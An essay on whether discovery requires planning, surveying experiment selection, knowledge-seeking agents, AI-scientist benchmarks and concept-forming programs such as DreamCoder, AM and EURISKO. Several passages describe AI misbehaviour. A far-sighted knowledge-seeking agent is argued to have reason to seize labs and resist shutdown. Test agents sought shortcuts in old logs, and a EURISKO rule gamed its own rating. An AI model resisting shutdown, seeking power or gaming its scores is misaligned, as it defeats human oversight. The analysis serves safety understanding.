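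The condition fails when tests are useful only in combination. Suppose a hall light is on exactly when its two switches are in opposite positions. Someone outside wants to know whether it is on and can make two checks, each of switch A, switch B or a light sensor that is right 60% of the time. If all combinations of switch positions are equally likely, checking one switch gives 0 bits of information about the light, while reading the sensor gives 0.03 bits. A one-step chooser therefore reads the sensor, then reads it again for the same reason, and is right 60% of the time. A planner checks both switches and is always right.

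Checking switch A raises the value of checking switch B from 0 bits to 1, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

One remedy is to broaden the question. If the chooser tries to learn the positions of the switches as well as the state of the light, checking either switch gives it 1 bit, so it checks both without looking ahead. But if the house has another 98 switches that control other things, checking any of those also gives 1 bit. If the chooser picked among all 100 at random, it would need about 67 checks on average to reach both of the switches that control the light. Broad curiosity can replace planning, but it takes many more checks when most of the things one could learn are irrelevant.

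A broader question doesn't help when the useful step itself reveals nothing. Suppose an astronomer learns 0.1 bits a night with the naked eye, and could learn 1 bit a night with a telescope that takes 30 nights to build. Over 100 nights, she learns 10 bits without the telescope and 70 bits if she builds it first. A one-step chooser compares 0 bits for a night of building with 0.1 bits for a night of watching, so it never starts building. It would have to look at least 34 nights ahead to see that building first yields more bits than watching.

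A person could fix this by adding "build a telescope and use it for 70 nights" to the menu as a single item with a cost. Golovin and Krause extend their guarantee to tests with different costs by choosing the test with the most benefit per unit of cost. The chooser could then pick the telescope without planning, because the person who wrote the menu had already planned it. If nobody has thought of the instrument, the discoverer must look ahead or have some other process that happens to build useful instruments.

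### Agents that seek only knowledge

An agent that plans every action for the sake of learning is at the other extreme from one-step choice. Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined such an agent in 2013. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes how it starts with a universal mixture of possible environments, much like Solomonoff's list of programs, and chooses its actions to maximise the total information it expects to gain over its lifetime of m steps. The agent is a one-step query chooser when m = 1, but it would build the telescope when m = 100.

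An earlier version by Orseau sought observations that were hard to predict. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that noise distracts such an agent. It would run test B forever, because a coin flip never becomes predictable. The 2013 agent ignores test B, because the result gives it no information about which environment it is in. In deterministic environments that a computer could simulate, both versions eventually perform as well as possible. Both are idealisations, because nobody could compute a mixture of all possible environments.

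An agent like this has reason to acquire money and power, though it doesn't value either for its own sake. The telescope calculation also applies to more computing power or somebody else's laboratory. If taking over the laboratory uses up 30 nights and makes each later night ten times as informative, the agent takes it over. Switching the agent off on night 50 would deprive it of up to 50 bits it expected from the remaining nights, so it has reason to prevent that too. In a simple world it would eventually run out of things to learn and lose interest, but our world probably has enough for it to keep learning for a very long time.

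The incentive comes mainly from looking far ahead, and only partly from the desire to learn. A one-step chooser gains nothing by preventing tomorrow's shutdown, because its score doesn't include tomorrow. It could still do harm if today's most informative experiment were dangerous. A discoverer that looks two steps ahead solves the problem with the hall light and has very little reason to take over laboratories. So how far ahead a discoverer has to look matters more for safety than whether it looks ahead at all.

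### Learning from someone else's choices

People apparently learn less from someone else's experiments than from their own identical ones, although an ideal learner would gain as much from either. In 2014, the psychologists Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis had some participants learn to sort objects into two categories by choosing which objects to see labelled. Other "yoked" participants saw the same objects in the same order but didn't choose them. The choosers learned the category better than the yoked participants when it depended on a single feature, but not when it combined two features.

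Choosing may have kept people more attentive. Markant and Gureckis instead favoured the explanation that people test the hypothesis they have in mind. In Wason's number task, suppose Ann is deciding between "steps of two" and "increasing", while Ben, who is watching, is deciding between "all even" and "increasing". Ann tries 2-4-8. The answer settles her question but doesn't help Ben, because 2-4-8 fits both of his rules.

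An ideal Bayesian would consider every rule at once and learn the same amount as Ann. Choosing observations helps because a learner can consider only a few hypotheses at a time. Real discoverers, including AI systems, have this limitation, so experiments that suit their current hypotheses should help them. Ann could choose such experiments without a plan, as long as she knew what she was unsure about.

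### Can AI systems choose good experiments?

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models as experimenters in ten simulated settings. The models had to predict, for example, how dugongs grow or when people prefer a small payment now to a larger one later. Each model ran up to ten experiments in a setting, and the researchers repeated this five times. They compared the expected information gain of each model's experiments with that of the best of 100 random experiments.

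The models, which are now old, struggled. Of these, GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments. Telling the models what they were studying often made their predictions worse, partly because they made strong assumptions and didn't revise them. In one setting, a model assumed that a signal faded symmetrically around a central point. Running more experiments increased the error in the payment task. One model predicted well in some settings even though it had chosen fairly uninformative experiments.

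BoxingGym scores experiments by their immediate information value, so it tests how well an agent chooses one experiment at a time. None of its settings requires building an instrument, and Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they supply the experimental set-ups and ignore limits on resources.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, gave newer models a harder task. For ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), researchers invented five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each had about five rules that don't hold on Earth, so textbook knowledge wouldn't reveal them and could mislead. A system called Albert had three to six simulated instruments per world and up to 24 hours to find the rules.

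Albert divides the work among several copies of a language model. After an initial exploration, a "Theorist" proposes hypotheses and experiments, a "Director" picks the most useful hypothesis to test, and a "Technician" carries out the experiment. They repeat this until the Director submits a theory. The researchers ran each model three times in each world and counted the best run:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
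| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | all 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Causal relationships | all but 1 | all |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months, and later models may well do better. The scoring was generous in that it didn't penalize false rules. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, point out that a model that finds three rules and invents two more may score the same as one that finds only the three. However, partly correct rules earned nothing.

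These results are good evidence that AI experimenters can find unfamiliar regularities by intervening. They are weaker evidence about new concepts, since a strange rule can still use familiar terms. They don't show that Albert had to choose its own experiments, because no other system received the same results without choosing them. They also leave open whether planning was needed, since ARIA's researchers fixed the overall procedure in advance and the Director might have been picking one good experiment at a time.

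A second ARIA test suggests that more freedom to organise a search doesn't automatically improve it. Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material, and each experiment after the first 15 reduced its score. Letting it write its own programs, or keep notes on strategy between attempts, brought little benefit overall. When the models could write programs, Gemini 3.1 found better materials than GPT-5.4, but it ran about 159 experiments on average, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini models also often wrote programs that were too large to finish.

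In early runs, some agents also had an unintended source of observations. They could see old logs and shared folders, and they sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't call this cheating, because earlier results are relevant evidence for an agent trying to solve the problem. They cut off access to the logs and concluded that anyone who designs such tests should expect agents to look for shortcuts.

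## Can trial and selection invent concepts without planning?

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that every real gain in knowledge comes from one process, which he called blind variation and selective retention. A system generates variants without information about which will work, tests them, and stores the good ones. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, quotes Campbell's claim that this process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements". The reasoning is that anyone who goes beyond what they know can't yet know which step is right.

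Cziko thinks Campbell went slightly too far. A locksmith can put a blank key into a lock and file it where the lock leaves marks, which produces a fit without any guessing. But this copies information that the lock already contained, and Cziko accepts Campbell's claim for knowledge that is really new. *The Principle of Blind Variation* extends the claim to educated guesses, because the knowledge behind them came from earlier trial and error. That makes the thesis very hard to refute, since any clever plan depends on some earlier trial and error, at least in the evolution of the planner's brain. It also makes the thesis less relevant to whether discovery requires planning, because an agent whose brain evolved blindly can still plan.

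### What "blind" means

"Blind" doesn't mean "random", although Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits to having treated them as the same for years while defending the theory. Simonton now rates each idea on three scales from 0 to 1: the initial probability p that the thinker produces it, its usefulness u, and how well the thinker knew beforehand how useful it would be, v. Then:

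creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

sightedness = p × u × v

An unlikely idea (p = 0.1) that turns out very useful (u = 0.9) and that the thinker had a hunch about (v = 0.5) has a creativity of about 0.41 and a sightedness of 0.045. A routine solution with 0.9 on all three scales has a creativity of 0.009 and a sightedness of 0.73.

So a highly creative idea has to be mostly blind, but only because Simonton defines creativity partly as surprise. The formulas also leave room for planning. When Thomas Edison looked for a filament for the light bulb, he couldn't tell which material would last, so each test was largely blind, but deciding to run the tests and getting the equipment for them still took planning.

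Gabora (2013) objects that selection is the wrong model for cases like Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch changed the standard by which Picasso judged the next, so he never compared them all by the same standard. If that is right, at least some creative work needs a process that revises its own standards.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, emphasizes testing in his 2026 talk "AI Creativity and Discovery". According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton grants that language and image models produce novelty but says they don't evaluate it, and "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost". The evaluation can come from a person choosing the best of several images, or from a checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs correctly. Sutton says systems that have such a test, including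 AlphaGo and the programming assistant Claude Code, make true discoveries.

None of those tests requires a planner. Sutton's complaint also applies more clearly to what a finished model produces than to how it learned. Training SciNet to reduce its prediction error was enough to produce angles as seen from the Sun. This wasn't strictly blind variation, because the training method calculates which way to move each weight. Cziko counts such networks as an exception to Campbell's rule, but notes that they can get stuck on a mediocre solution until somebody restarts them from new random weights.

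### Invention without foresight

Natural selection is the best evidence that trial and selection can invent things. Mutations arise regardless of what an animal will need, and selection depends only on how well the animal survives and reproduces now. Together they have produced eyes, wings and immune systems.

These are not concepts, since evolution has no thoughts. But evolution also built minds and gave some of them units of thought, such as the sense of approximate quantity that Carey finds in babies. A baby can apply this sense to new objects, and no ancestor worked it out by reasoning. So a process without foresight has produced at least simple concepts, although it needed vast populations and hundreds of millions of years.

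Evolution would have needed far longer still if it had to find each design in a single step. Cziko gives the example of a thief with a stolen bank card who has to try up to 10,000 PINs. Each failure eliminates one number and gives no hint about the rest. If the cash machine displayed how many digits were in the right place, the thief could change one digit at a time, keep whatever raised the count, and finish within 40 tries. With a 20-digit PIN, the thief would need up to 200 tries instead of up to 10^20.

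Selection is efficient when something half right scores better than something wrong. For example, a patch of light-sensitive skin is useful to an animal long before it becomes an eye. But half of a scientific concept often explains nothing, so selection has no partial success to build on.

A trial-and-selection searcher, unlike an eliminator with a fixed list, can also build on its earlier successes. Several computer programs do this by combining and naming parts of their old solutions.

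### Naming whatever repeats

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe the best-known of these programs. It invents terms by a method that computer scientists call library learning:

1. DreamCoder receives a set of tasks, most of them specified by a few inputs and the right outputs. For each task it tries programs, the most probable first, until one fits.
2. It compares its solutions and looks for fragments that they share.
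3. It gives a fragment a name if that makes the library and the solutions shorter in total. Later programs can then use the fragment as a single step.
4. It trains a neural network to look at a task and guess which parts of the library the solution will need. Half the training tasks are ones it has solved, and the other half come from random programs that it writes with its library. (These are the "dreams".)
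5. It goes back to the tasks with a bigger library and a better guide.

The third step creates a new concept by naming a fragment when doing so reduces the total number of tokens. Suppose a ten-token fragment appears 20 times, which takes 200 tokens. With a one-token name, the definition takes 10 tokens and the uses take 20, for a total of 30. If the fragment appears only once, naming it uses 11 tokens instead of 10, so it stays unnamed. If it appears twice, naming it uses 12 tokens instead of 20, so it gets a name.

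Shared fragments can be hard to see. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number may look different in basic code. DreamCoder therefore also searches rewritten versions of each solution that do the same thing. This pair has about 10^14 rewritings, but DreamCoder stores them compactly enough to search them in minutes instead of centuries. It finds that both programs contain "do something to each item in a list", which programmers call "map".

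Naming concepts makes a search easier by reducing the number of steps. Ellis and colleagues give the example of sorting a list. In DreamCoder's original vocabulary, the solution takes 32 function calls, and finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years. With the learned library, the solution takes five, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. If each step originally had ten sensible choices and the library added 20 more, the search would shrink from 10^32 programs to 30^5, or about 24 million.

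DreamCoder invented several terms on the way to sorting lists. It first learned "filter", which keeps only the items that pass some test. It used "filter" to define the largest number in a list, then the nth largest, and then it sorted lists by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. "The nth largest" served as a subgoal, like boron chemistry in the nanobot argument, but DreamCoder named it because doing so shortened programs it had already written, not because it would help with sorting.

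That is a counterexample to the idea that useful intermediate steps must come from a planner. The developers didn't tell DreamCoder which concepts to form, but they did choose the 108 tasks it trained on besides sorting. Without those tasks, it would have had no easier solutions to take fragments from.

DreamCoder did well in quite different subjects. Before learning, it solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems within ten minutes, and after learning it solved 79.6%. It also solved nearly all the test problems that involved writing programs to draw pictures or build towers of blocks. No rival method solved more than 60%, nor did any version of DreamCoder that lacked either the naming or the dreaming.

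Ellis and colleagues also gave the system numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from exam revision sheets. The system started with arithmetic and a few operations on lists. It first invented the basic operations on vectors, and after eight rounds it had learned 93% of the laws and identities. It also formed a template for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

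But the data gave DreamCoder the quantities that appear in each law. Someone had already worked out that mass and charge were worth measuring. DreamCoder discovered what the formulas had in common, which is a concept like "prime number", extremely useful and definable from the start in its existing vocabulary.

### Earlier and later inventors of terms

Logic programming researchers had a version of this idea decades earlier, called "predicate invention". In 1988, Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine described a program called CIGOL that introduced new terms to simplify its rules. A person then decided whether to keep each term.

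Suppose such a program has data on who is whose mother and father, and has to define "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "great-great-grandparent". Each link in the chain can be a mother or a father, so the three definitions need 4, 8 and 16 rules, or 28 in all. If the program invents "parent", it needs two rules for that and one for each of the other three, for a total of five.

An invented term can also do more than abbreviate. If a program defines an ancestor as a parent, or a parent of an ancestor, it can define "related" as "having an ancestor in common". Without a term that refers to itself, the program would need a separate rule for siblings, cousins, second cousins and so on, so no finite set of ordinary rules about mothers and fathers can replace "ancestor". This brings the term closer to a new basic concept, even though the program found it by looking for shorter descriptions.

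Later systems learned libraries faster and made them easier to read. Stitch, which Matthew Bowers and colleagues published in 2023, finds shared fragments thousands of times faster than DreamCoder. In LILO, published the same year by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, a language model writes solutions, Stitch finds the fragments they share, and the language model gives each fragment a readable name and description. The descriptions helped the model use the fragments correctly.

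Naming a library entry doesn't guarantee that it will be reused. In 2024, Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems in which language models built libraries for mathematics. The systems hardly ever reused their library entries, and their reported gains in accuracy seemed to come mainly from correcting mistakes and comparing several answers. Most of those entries don't qualify as concepts if a concept is defined as something reusable.

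### Programs that improve programs

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, applied trial and selection to open problems in mathematics. One was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions along each axis such that no three points form a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. Researchers wrote a program that adds points one at a time in order of priority. A language model wrote variants of the part that sets the priorities, using earlier successes as examples, and a fixed test counted the points each variant produced. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

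The most interesting concept, a symmetry, came from people who read the search's programs. In a related problem with twelve coordinates, they noticed that the code treated the coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the solution unchanged. They then restricted the search to solutions with this symmetry, which improved the results further.

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, edits whole programs and can work with several scores at once. It found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. The new method is a long list of coefficients that anyone can use without learning a new concept, and it is hard to say whether the list contains one.

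Neither system is a clean test of blind search. Their variants come from language models trained on a great deal of human code and mathematics, and a model may plan while it writes a single variant. The developers also chose problems whose answers a computer can score quickly. Counting points is easy, but writing a test that could identify a promising first sketch of "energy" or "gene" would be much harder.

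### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

DeepMind's self-taught chess program AlphaZero has concepts that its developers didn't supply. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be decoded from its network, although it was never trained on human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025) describes a search for concepts that humans lacked.

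When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. At each step of a continuation, the network's internal state is a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues searched for a set of weights, v, such that

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at every step they compared. The weighted sum then measures something that AlphaZero's preferred line has more of. (For things that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality runs the other way.) They kept the weights as small as possible overall, so that most were zero.

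Many such sums mean nothing useful, so a candidate had to pass two tests. The first was whether AlphaZero could teach it. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions that illustrated the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of candidates. The second was whether patterns from AlphaZero's games described the concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

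Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
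| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores changed by whole puzzles and fell on two concepts, which gives at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The gain would still be hard to attribute to chance, but nobody studied unrelated AlphaZero moves for comparison. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility the researchers raise.

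It is also unclear what the concepts are. Schut and colleagues describe one as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims while improving the position of your own pieces, and concede that the link between its examples isn't obvious. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a different network that plays at grandmaster level, described in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. The network's early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

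AlphaZero plans its moves, but whether it needed to plan to form its concepts is a separate question. In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, let a black pawn chase it off, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour only drew the pawn forward. A few moves later, a queen sacrifice that would otherwise have lost the game worked because of the pawn's new position.

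Looking ahead also shaped what AlphaZero's network learned. In training, the network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses those estimates to look further ahead. The network then learns to match the search's choices and the result of the game, so its concepts come partly from imitating a planner. But AlphaZero doesn't plan its own learning. Its training repeats one fixed procedure, with no step that identifies a weakness, such as poor evaluation of king safety, and chooses practice to correct it. The network learns whatever concepts help it predict good moves and results.

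An older program suggests that deep search isn't always necessary. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. The first versions chose each move by evaluating only the positions they could reach immediately, yet the program learned to choose some unusual opening moves that experts later adopted. It evaluated each position by estimating the chance of eventually winning, so the estimates took later play into account without the program working it out move by move. Backgammon may suit this approach unusually well, because the dice force a player to explore.

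### When the score points the wrong way

Winning is a reliable test in games, but most of science lacks a test that reliable. A test that looks sensible can make a problem harder, as Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed in 2011 with simulated robots in a maze. They evolved the robots' controllers by trial and selection, scoring each robot by how close to the exit it finished. The maze had dead ends near the exit, so the search kept selecting robots that got stuck in them, and it solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs.

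Lehman and Stanley then ignored the exit and scored each robot by how far it finished from where other robots had finished. This method, called novelty search, solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. Once robots had been to the dead ends, going there again earned nothing, so the search moved on to robots that could get around the walls.

The experiment is stronger evidence against selection with a fixed goal than it is for or against planning. A planner that understood the maze would also have walked away from the exit to get around a wall. Novelty search makes the same detours without understanding anything, but it has to explore in every direction to find them. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, novelty search lost most of its advantage because robots could finish in endless new places in the empty space outside. Someone also has to decide what counts as different. Final position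 was a good choice for a maze, but the number of left turns might have been useless.

Stanley's group found a less controlled example on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. One visitor bred a convincing car whose ancestors included a picture that looked like an alien's face, which nobody trying to breed a car would have kept. Researchers later had a program try to recreate some of the site's best pictures by selecting for similarity to them, and it usually failed. The visitors succeeded without a fixed test or a long-term plan, but at every step a person judged which picture was interesting enough to continue from.

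## Does a discoverer have to decide what to think about?

Unlike Picbreeder, a program working alone has no visitors to judge which idea to pursue. Its developers might fix in advance what it computes. It might use metacognition, which hard discoveries plausibly need, according to the argument for a planner. It might also be curious, valuing learning for its own sake. Early discovery programs are a good test of whether discovery needs metacognition or curiosity, because their rules are simple enough to follow by hand.

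### Inventing mass from a table

BACON had almost no say in what it thought about. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues wrote several versions of it in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *BACON.5* describes one that looks for constancies and trends in tables of data, defines new terms from them and postulates "intrinsic properties" of objects. Its basic rules are roughly these:

- If a quantity stays constant, record it as a law.
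- If two quantities rise together, look at their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, look at their product.

Three imaginary planets orbit their sun at distances D of 1, 4 and 9, with periods P of 1, 8 and 27. The rules lead from D/P to D²/P and then to D³/P², which is 1 for all three planets and so gives Kepler's third law.

Inertial mass takes one more rule. Suppose someone joins pairs of carts with a compressed spring, releases them and records how fast each accelerates. With made-up numbers, the table might look like this:

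| Carts | Accelerations, weak spring | Accelerations, strong spring | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 6 and 3 | 10 and 5 | 2 |
| A and C | 6 and 2 | 12 and 4 | 3 |
| A and D | 6 and 1 | 12 and 2 | 6 |
| B and C | 6 and 4 | 9 and 6 | 1.5 |
| B and D | 6 and 2 | 9 and 3 | 3 |

1. Within each pair, the accelerations rise together, so BACON computes their ratio and finds that it is constant.
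2. When A is the first cart, the ratio depends on which cart is second. But "B" and "C" are names, and no formula can contain them. The extra rule deals with this by inventing a number for each cart: 2 for B, 3 for C and 6 for D.
3. So far this only gives the ratios a new name. When B is the first cart, though, dividing the second cart's number by the ratio gives 3/1.5 = 2 and 6/3 = 2. That is another constant, and it equals B's own number.
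4. It follows that number × acceleration is the same for both carts in a pair. This predicts a ratio of 2 for C and D, which nobody has tested together.

The number the program invents is inertial mass, measured in units of cart A's mass. DreamCoder received masses as data, but this program received only names and accelerations. So a program can form at least a simple concept of mass by applying fixed rules to a table, without noticing confusion, setting a subgoal or choosing a topic.

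However, people had already chosen to measure acceleration and ignore the carts' colour and price, and had picked an experiment in which mass was the only property that mattered. BACON shows that the last step in discovering mass can be mechanical, but a discoverer without such a table would still have to find out what to put in it.

### AM's agenda

Douglas Lenat's program AM, completed in 1976, had much more to decide. It started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb. It had no theorem to prove and no set endpoint. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes its agenda, a list of small tasks such as "find a generalisation of primes", each with reasons and a priority. AM repeatedly carried out the highest-priority task, which usually suggested more tasks. In an hour it rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including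 the natural numbers and arithmetic.

One of AM's routes began when it looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. It had a rule that when nearly everything fails a test, a weaker test may be more interesting, and applying this rule led it to "has the same length as", a step towards number. Later, once AM had multiplication, it used a rule to look at the inverse of any interesting operation and got divisors. A third rule was to look at extreme cases, and the numbers with the fewest divisors include the primes. AM then restricted addition to primes and looked for cases where two primes add up to a third. One of the two has to be 2, so the other prime and the total differ by two, and AM had found twin primes in an unusual way.

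*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how the same restriction led AM to Goldbach's conjecture. AM compared the sums of primes with the concepts it already had and found that the sums matched the even numbers. It never proved anything, but it proposed a conjecture that mathematicians had taken seriously for more than two centuries.

AM managed its own thinking in a limited sense, by ranking tasks according to how promising they looked. This is closer to curiosity than to planning, because AM never added a task to its agenda as a step in a longer sequence it had worked out. The exact ranking may not have mattered much, since AM kept working when Lenat deliberately mistuned it in various ways.

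The further AM got from its starting concepts, the worse it did. Lenat first blamed its rules of thumb, which suited sets better than the new fields it had opened up. He later decided that much of AM's success had come from its programming language, Lisp. AM stored each concept as a Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. Lisp suits mathematics so well that small changes to short programs often produced something useful. *EURISKO* gives the example of replacing "set" with "list" in the program for "a set whose members are all sets", which produces another sensible concept, "a list whose members are all lists". As AM built concepts on top of other concepts, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful.

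Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, drew a general lesson from this about how much representation matters when a program forms theories. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, criticized the program's techniques as obscure despite its impressive performance. Lenat (1982), replying to a critique, agreed that the obscure parts were central to how AM worked, and said that writing and testing tiny Lisp programs was a fundamental source of its power.

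Haase adds that Lenat helped with the interpretation. To get from lists to numbers, AM used a rule that replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that any two lists of three items became identical. Lenat named the results "Numbers". The rule recognised only a few simple ways of grouping lists and couldn't work on its own output, so AM used it just once.

It's hard to say how much AM's agenda contributed. In 1987, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM's behaviour a success but the research method a failure, because nobody had run follow-up studies to explain why AM worked and why it stopped.

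### A program that revised its own rules

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated its rules of thumb as concepts it could change. It chose a topic, then a task within that topic, then a rule to apply. Each topic had its own agenda so that EURISKO would stay with it through dull periods, because Lenat thought a researcher who gives up whenever progress slows will make only superficial discoveries. EURISKO also recorded how its rules performed and used the records to write new ones, which is closer to metacognition. It once changed an AND to an OR in a rule, found the change useless, and wrote rules against making such changes again.

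EURISKO's best-known success was winning a tournament in which players designed fleets of spaceships. Most entrants brought about 20 big ships with huge guns. After 1,300 hours of computing time spent simulating battles, EURISKO arrived at 96 slower, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. Some of its strangest ideas came from accidents. In one simulation, a tiny lifeboat was the only ship in its fleet to survive, because nothing could hit it, so EURISKO made a rule of including such a ship. Lenat went through the results about every 12 hours, removing bad rules and rewarding good ones. He divided the credit 60/40 between himself and EURISKO and said that neither could have won alone.

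Self-direction also caused trouble. EURISKO could in principle rewrite the code that controlled its choice of tasks, but Lenat says this always led to bugs. One rule rose to nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually had to put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it. A system that evaluates its own thinking needs a standard it can't change, and in EURISKO's case a person had to supply it.

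### Can a program learn what is interesting?

HR, a program by Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh, replaced AM's many rules with a few general ways of building concepts and a set of numerical measures of interest. It might begin with "b divides a", count the divisors of each number, and then pick out the numbers divisible by that count, such as twelve, which has six divisors. Colton called these numbers refactorable, and only later learned that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990. HR also produced the conjecture that odd refactorable numbers are always square. This is true because the count of divisors divides an odd number, so it must be odd too, and only squares have an odd number of divisors.

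Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, re-created several of HR's measures and tested how much they help. A program started with basic arithmetic and had 60 seconds to form definitions and conjectures, using a measure of interest to decide what to develop. The researchers counted how many it found of 180 items they had taken from a number theory textbook.

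| How the program chose what to develop | Average items found |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 4.4 |
| Novelty | 5.1 |
| Parsimony: concepts with fewer inputs | 4.9 |
| Applicability: a larger share of known cases are examples | 5.7 |
| Comprehensibility: fewer steps to construct | 8.6 |
| Equal mix of HR's measures | 5.9 |
| Best measure from evolutionary search | 22.4 |
| The same, with a library of reusable parts | 24.0 |

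The novelty result means little, because the published formula gives a higher score to a concept whose examples match those of many others, which is the opposite of novelty. The last two rows are much more interesting, because they test measures developed by trial and selection. A language model wrote variants of the measures, and only those that led to the most items were kept. Each measure rates one concept at a time, without predicting what will follow from it. So trial and selection, with no planning by the discoverer, produced a way of directing thought that found about five times as many items as chance.

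The test rewards rediscovery, though, and a measure that works for textbook mathematics may not help a program find new mathematics. The search also had trouble with what Tsoukalas and colleagues call bottlenecks. A program can reach much of number theory only after it has the concept of a prime, but by the time theirs found primes, it had accumulated so many other concepts that useful work on primes got lost among them. A program that looked ahead might have tried to find primes earlier, or at least discarded some of the other concepts.

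### What is a thought worth?

In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general theory of how a reasoner should decide what to compute. A thought is worth the improvement it is expected to make to a decision, minus what it costs:

value of a thought = E[value of the best choice after thinking] − value of the best choice now − cost of thinking

Suppose a mathematician has time for one serious attempt at a theorem. She gives method A a 50% chance of working and method B a 40% chance. She could first check whether B's main step holds in two dimensions, which she thinks is equally likely to hold or fail. B's chance rises to 75% if the step holds and drops to 5% if it fails.

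Without the check, she should use A, with a 50% chance of success. With the check, she uses B half the time and A the other half, so her chance is 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 50% = 62.5%. The check therefore adds 12.5 percentage points, before counting the time it takes. If each hour she spends on it lowers her chance of finishing by 2 points, a two-hour check adds 8.5 points overall and a seven-hour check isn't worth doing. If good news would raise B only to 45%, the check has no value for this decision, however interesting it is, because she would still use A.

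She does the check because it should improve a later choice, even though it proves nothing she set out to prove and changes nothing outside her head. That makes it internal planning, though only one step deep. This kind of planning doesn't require goals about the outside world. A system whose only goal was accurate prediction could choose its next calculation in the same way.

Working out the value of a thought also takes thought, so a reasoner that did this before every thought would never get started. Russell and Wefald avoided this regress by using quick, fixed estimates and considering one computation at a time. Their Othello program chose which positions to analyse in this way, and it beat a standard program while examining fewer positions. Considering computations one at a time undervalues two that are useful only together, and choosing experiments one at a time has the same weakness.

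If thinking used no resources, no thought could have negative value, and a reasoner could think every possible thought. In this theory, therefore, metacognition only saves resources, and whether discovery needs it depends on how much it saves.

### Curiosity as a reward

Russell and Wefald's formula requires a decision to improve, and someone exploring a new field may not have one. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since about 1990, proposes rewarding a learner for getting better at compressing what it has seen:

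reward = C(old model, data so far) − C(new model, data so far)

Here C is the number of bits needed to describe the data using the model. Suppose a learner is given three files of 1,000 bits each. The first is random noise and takes 1,000 bits to describe however long the learner studies it, so the reward is zero. The second is all zeros, which the learner can already describe in 20 bits, so the reward is also zero. The third takes 1,000 bits until the learner finds a pattern that reduces it to 400, which gives a reward of 600. After that, the third file gives no further reward either.

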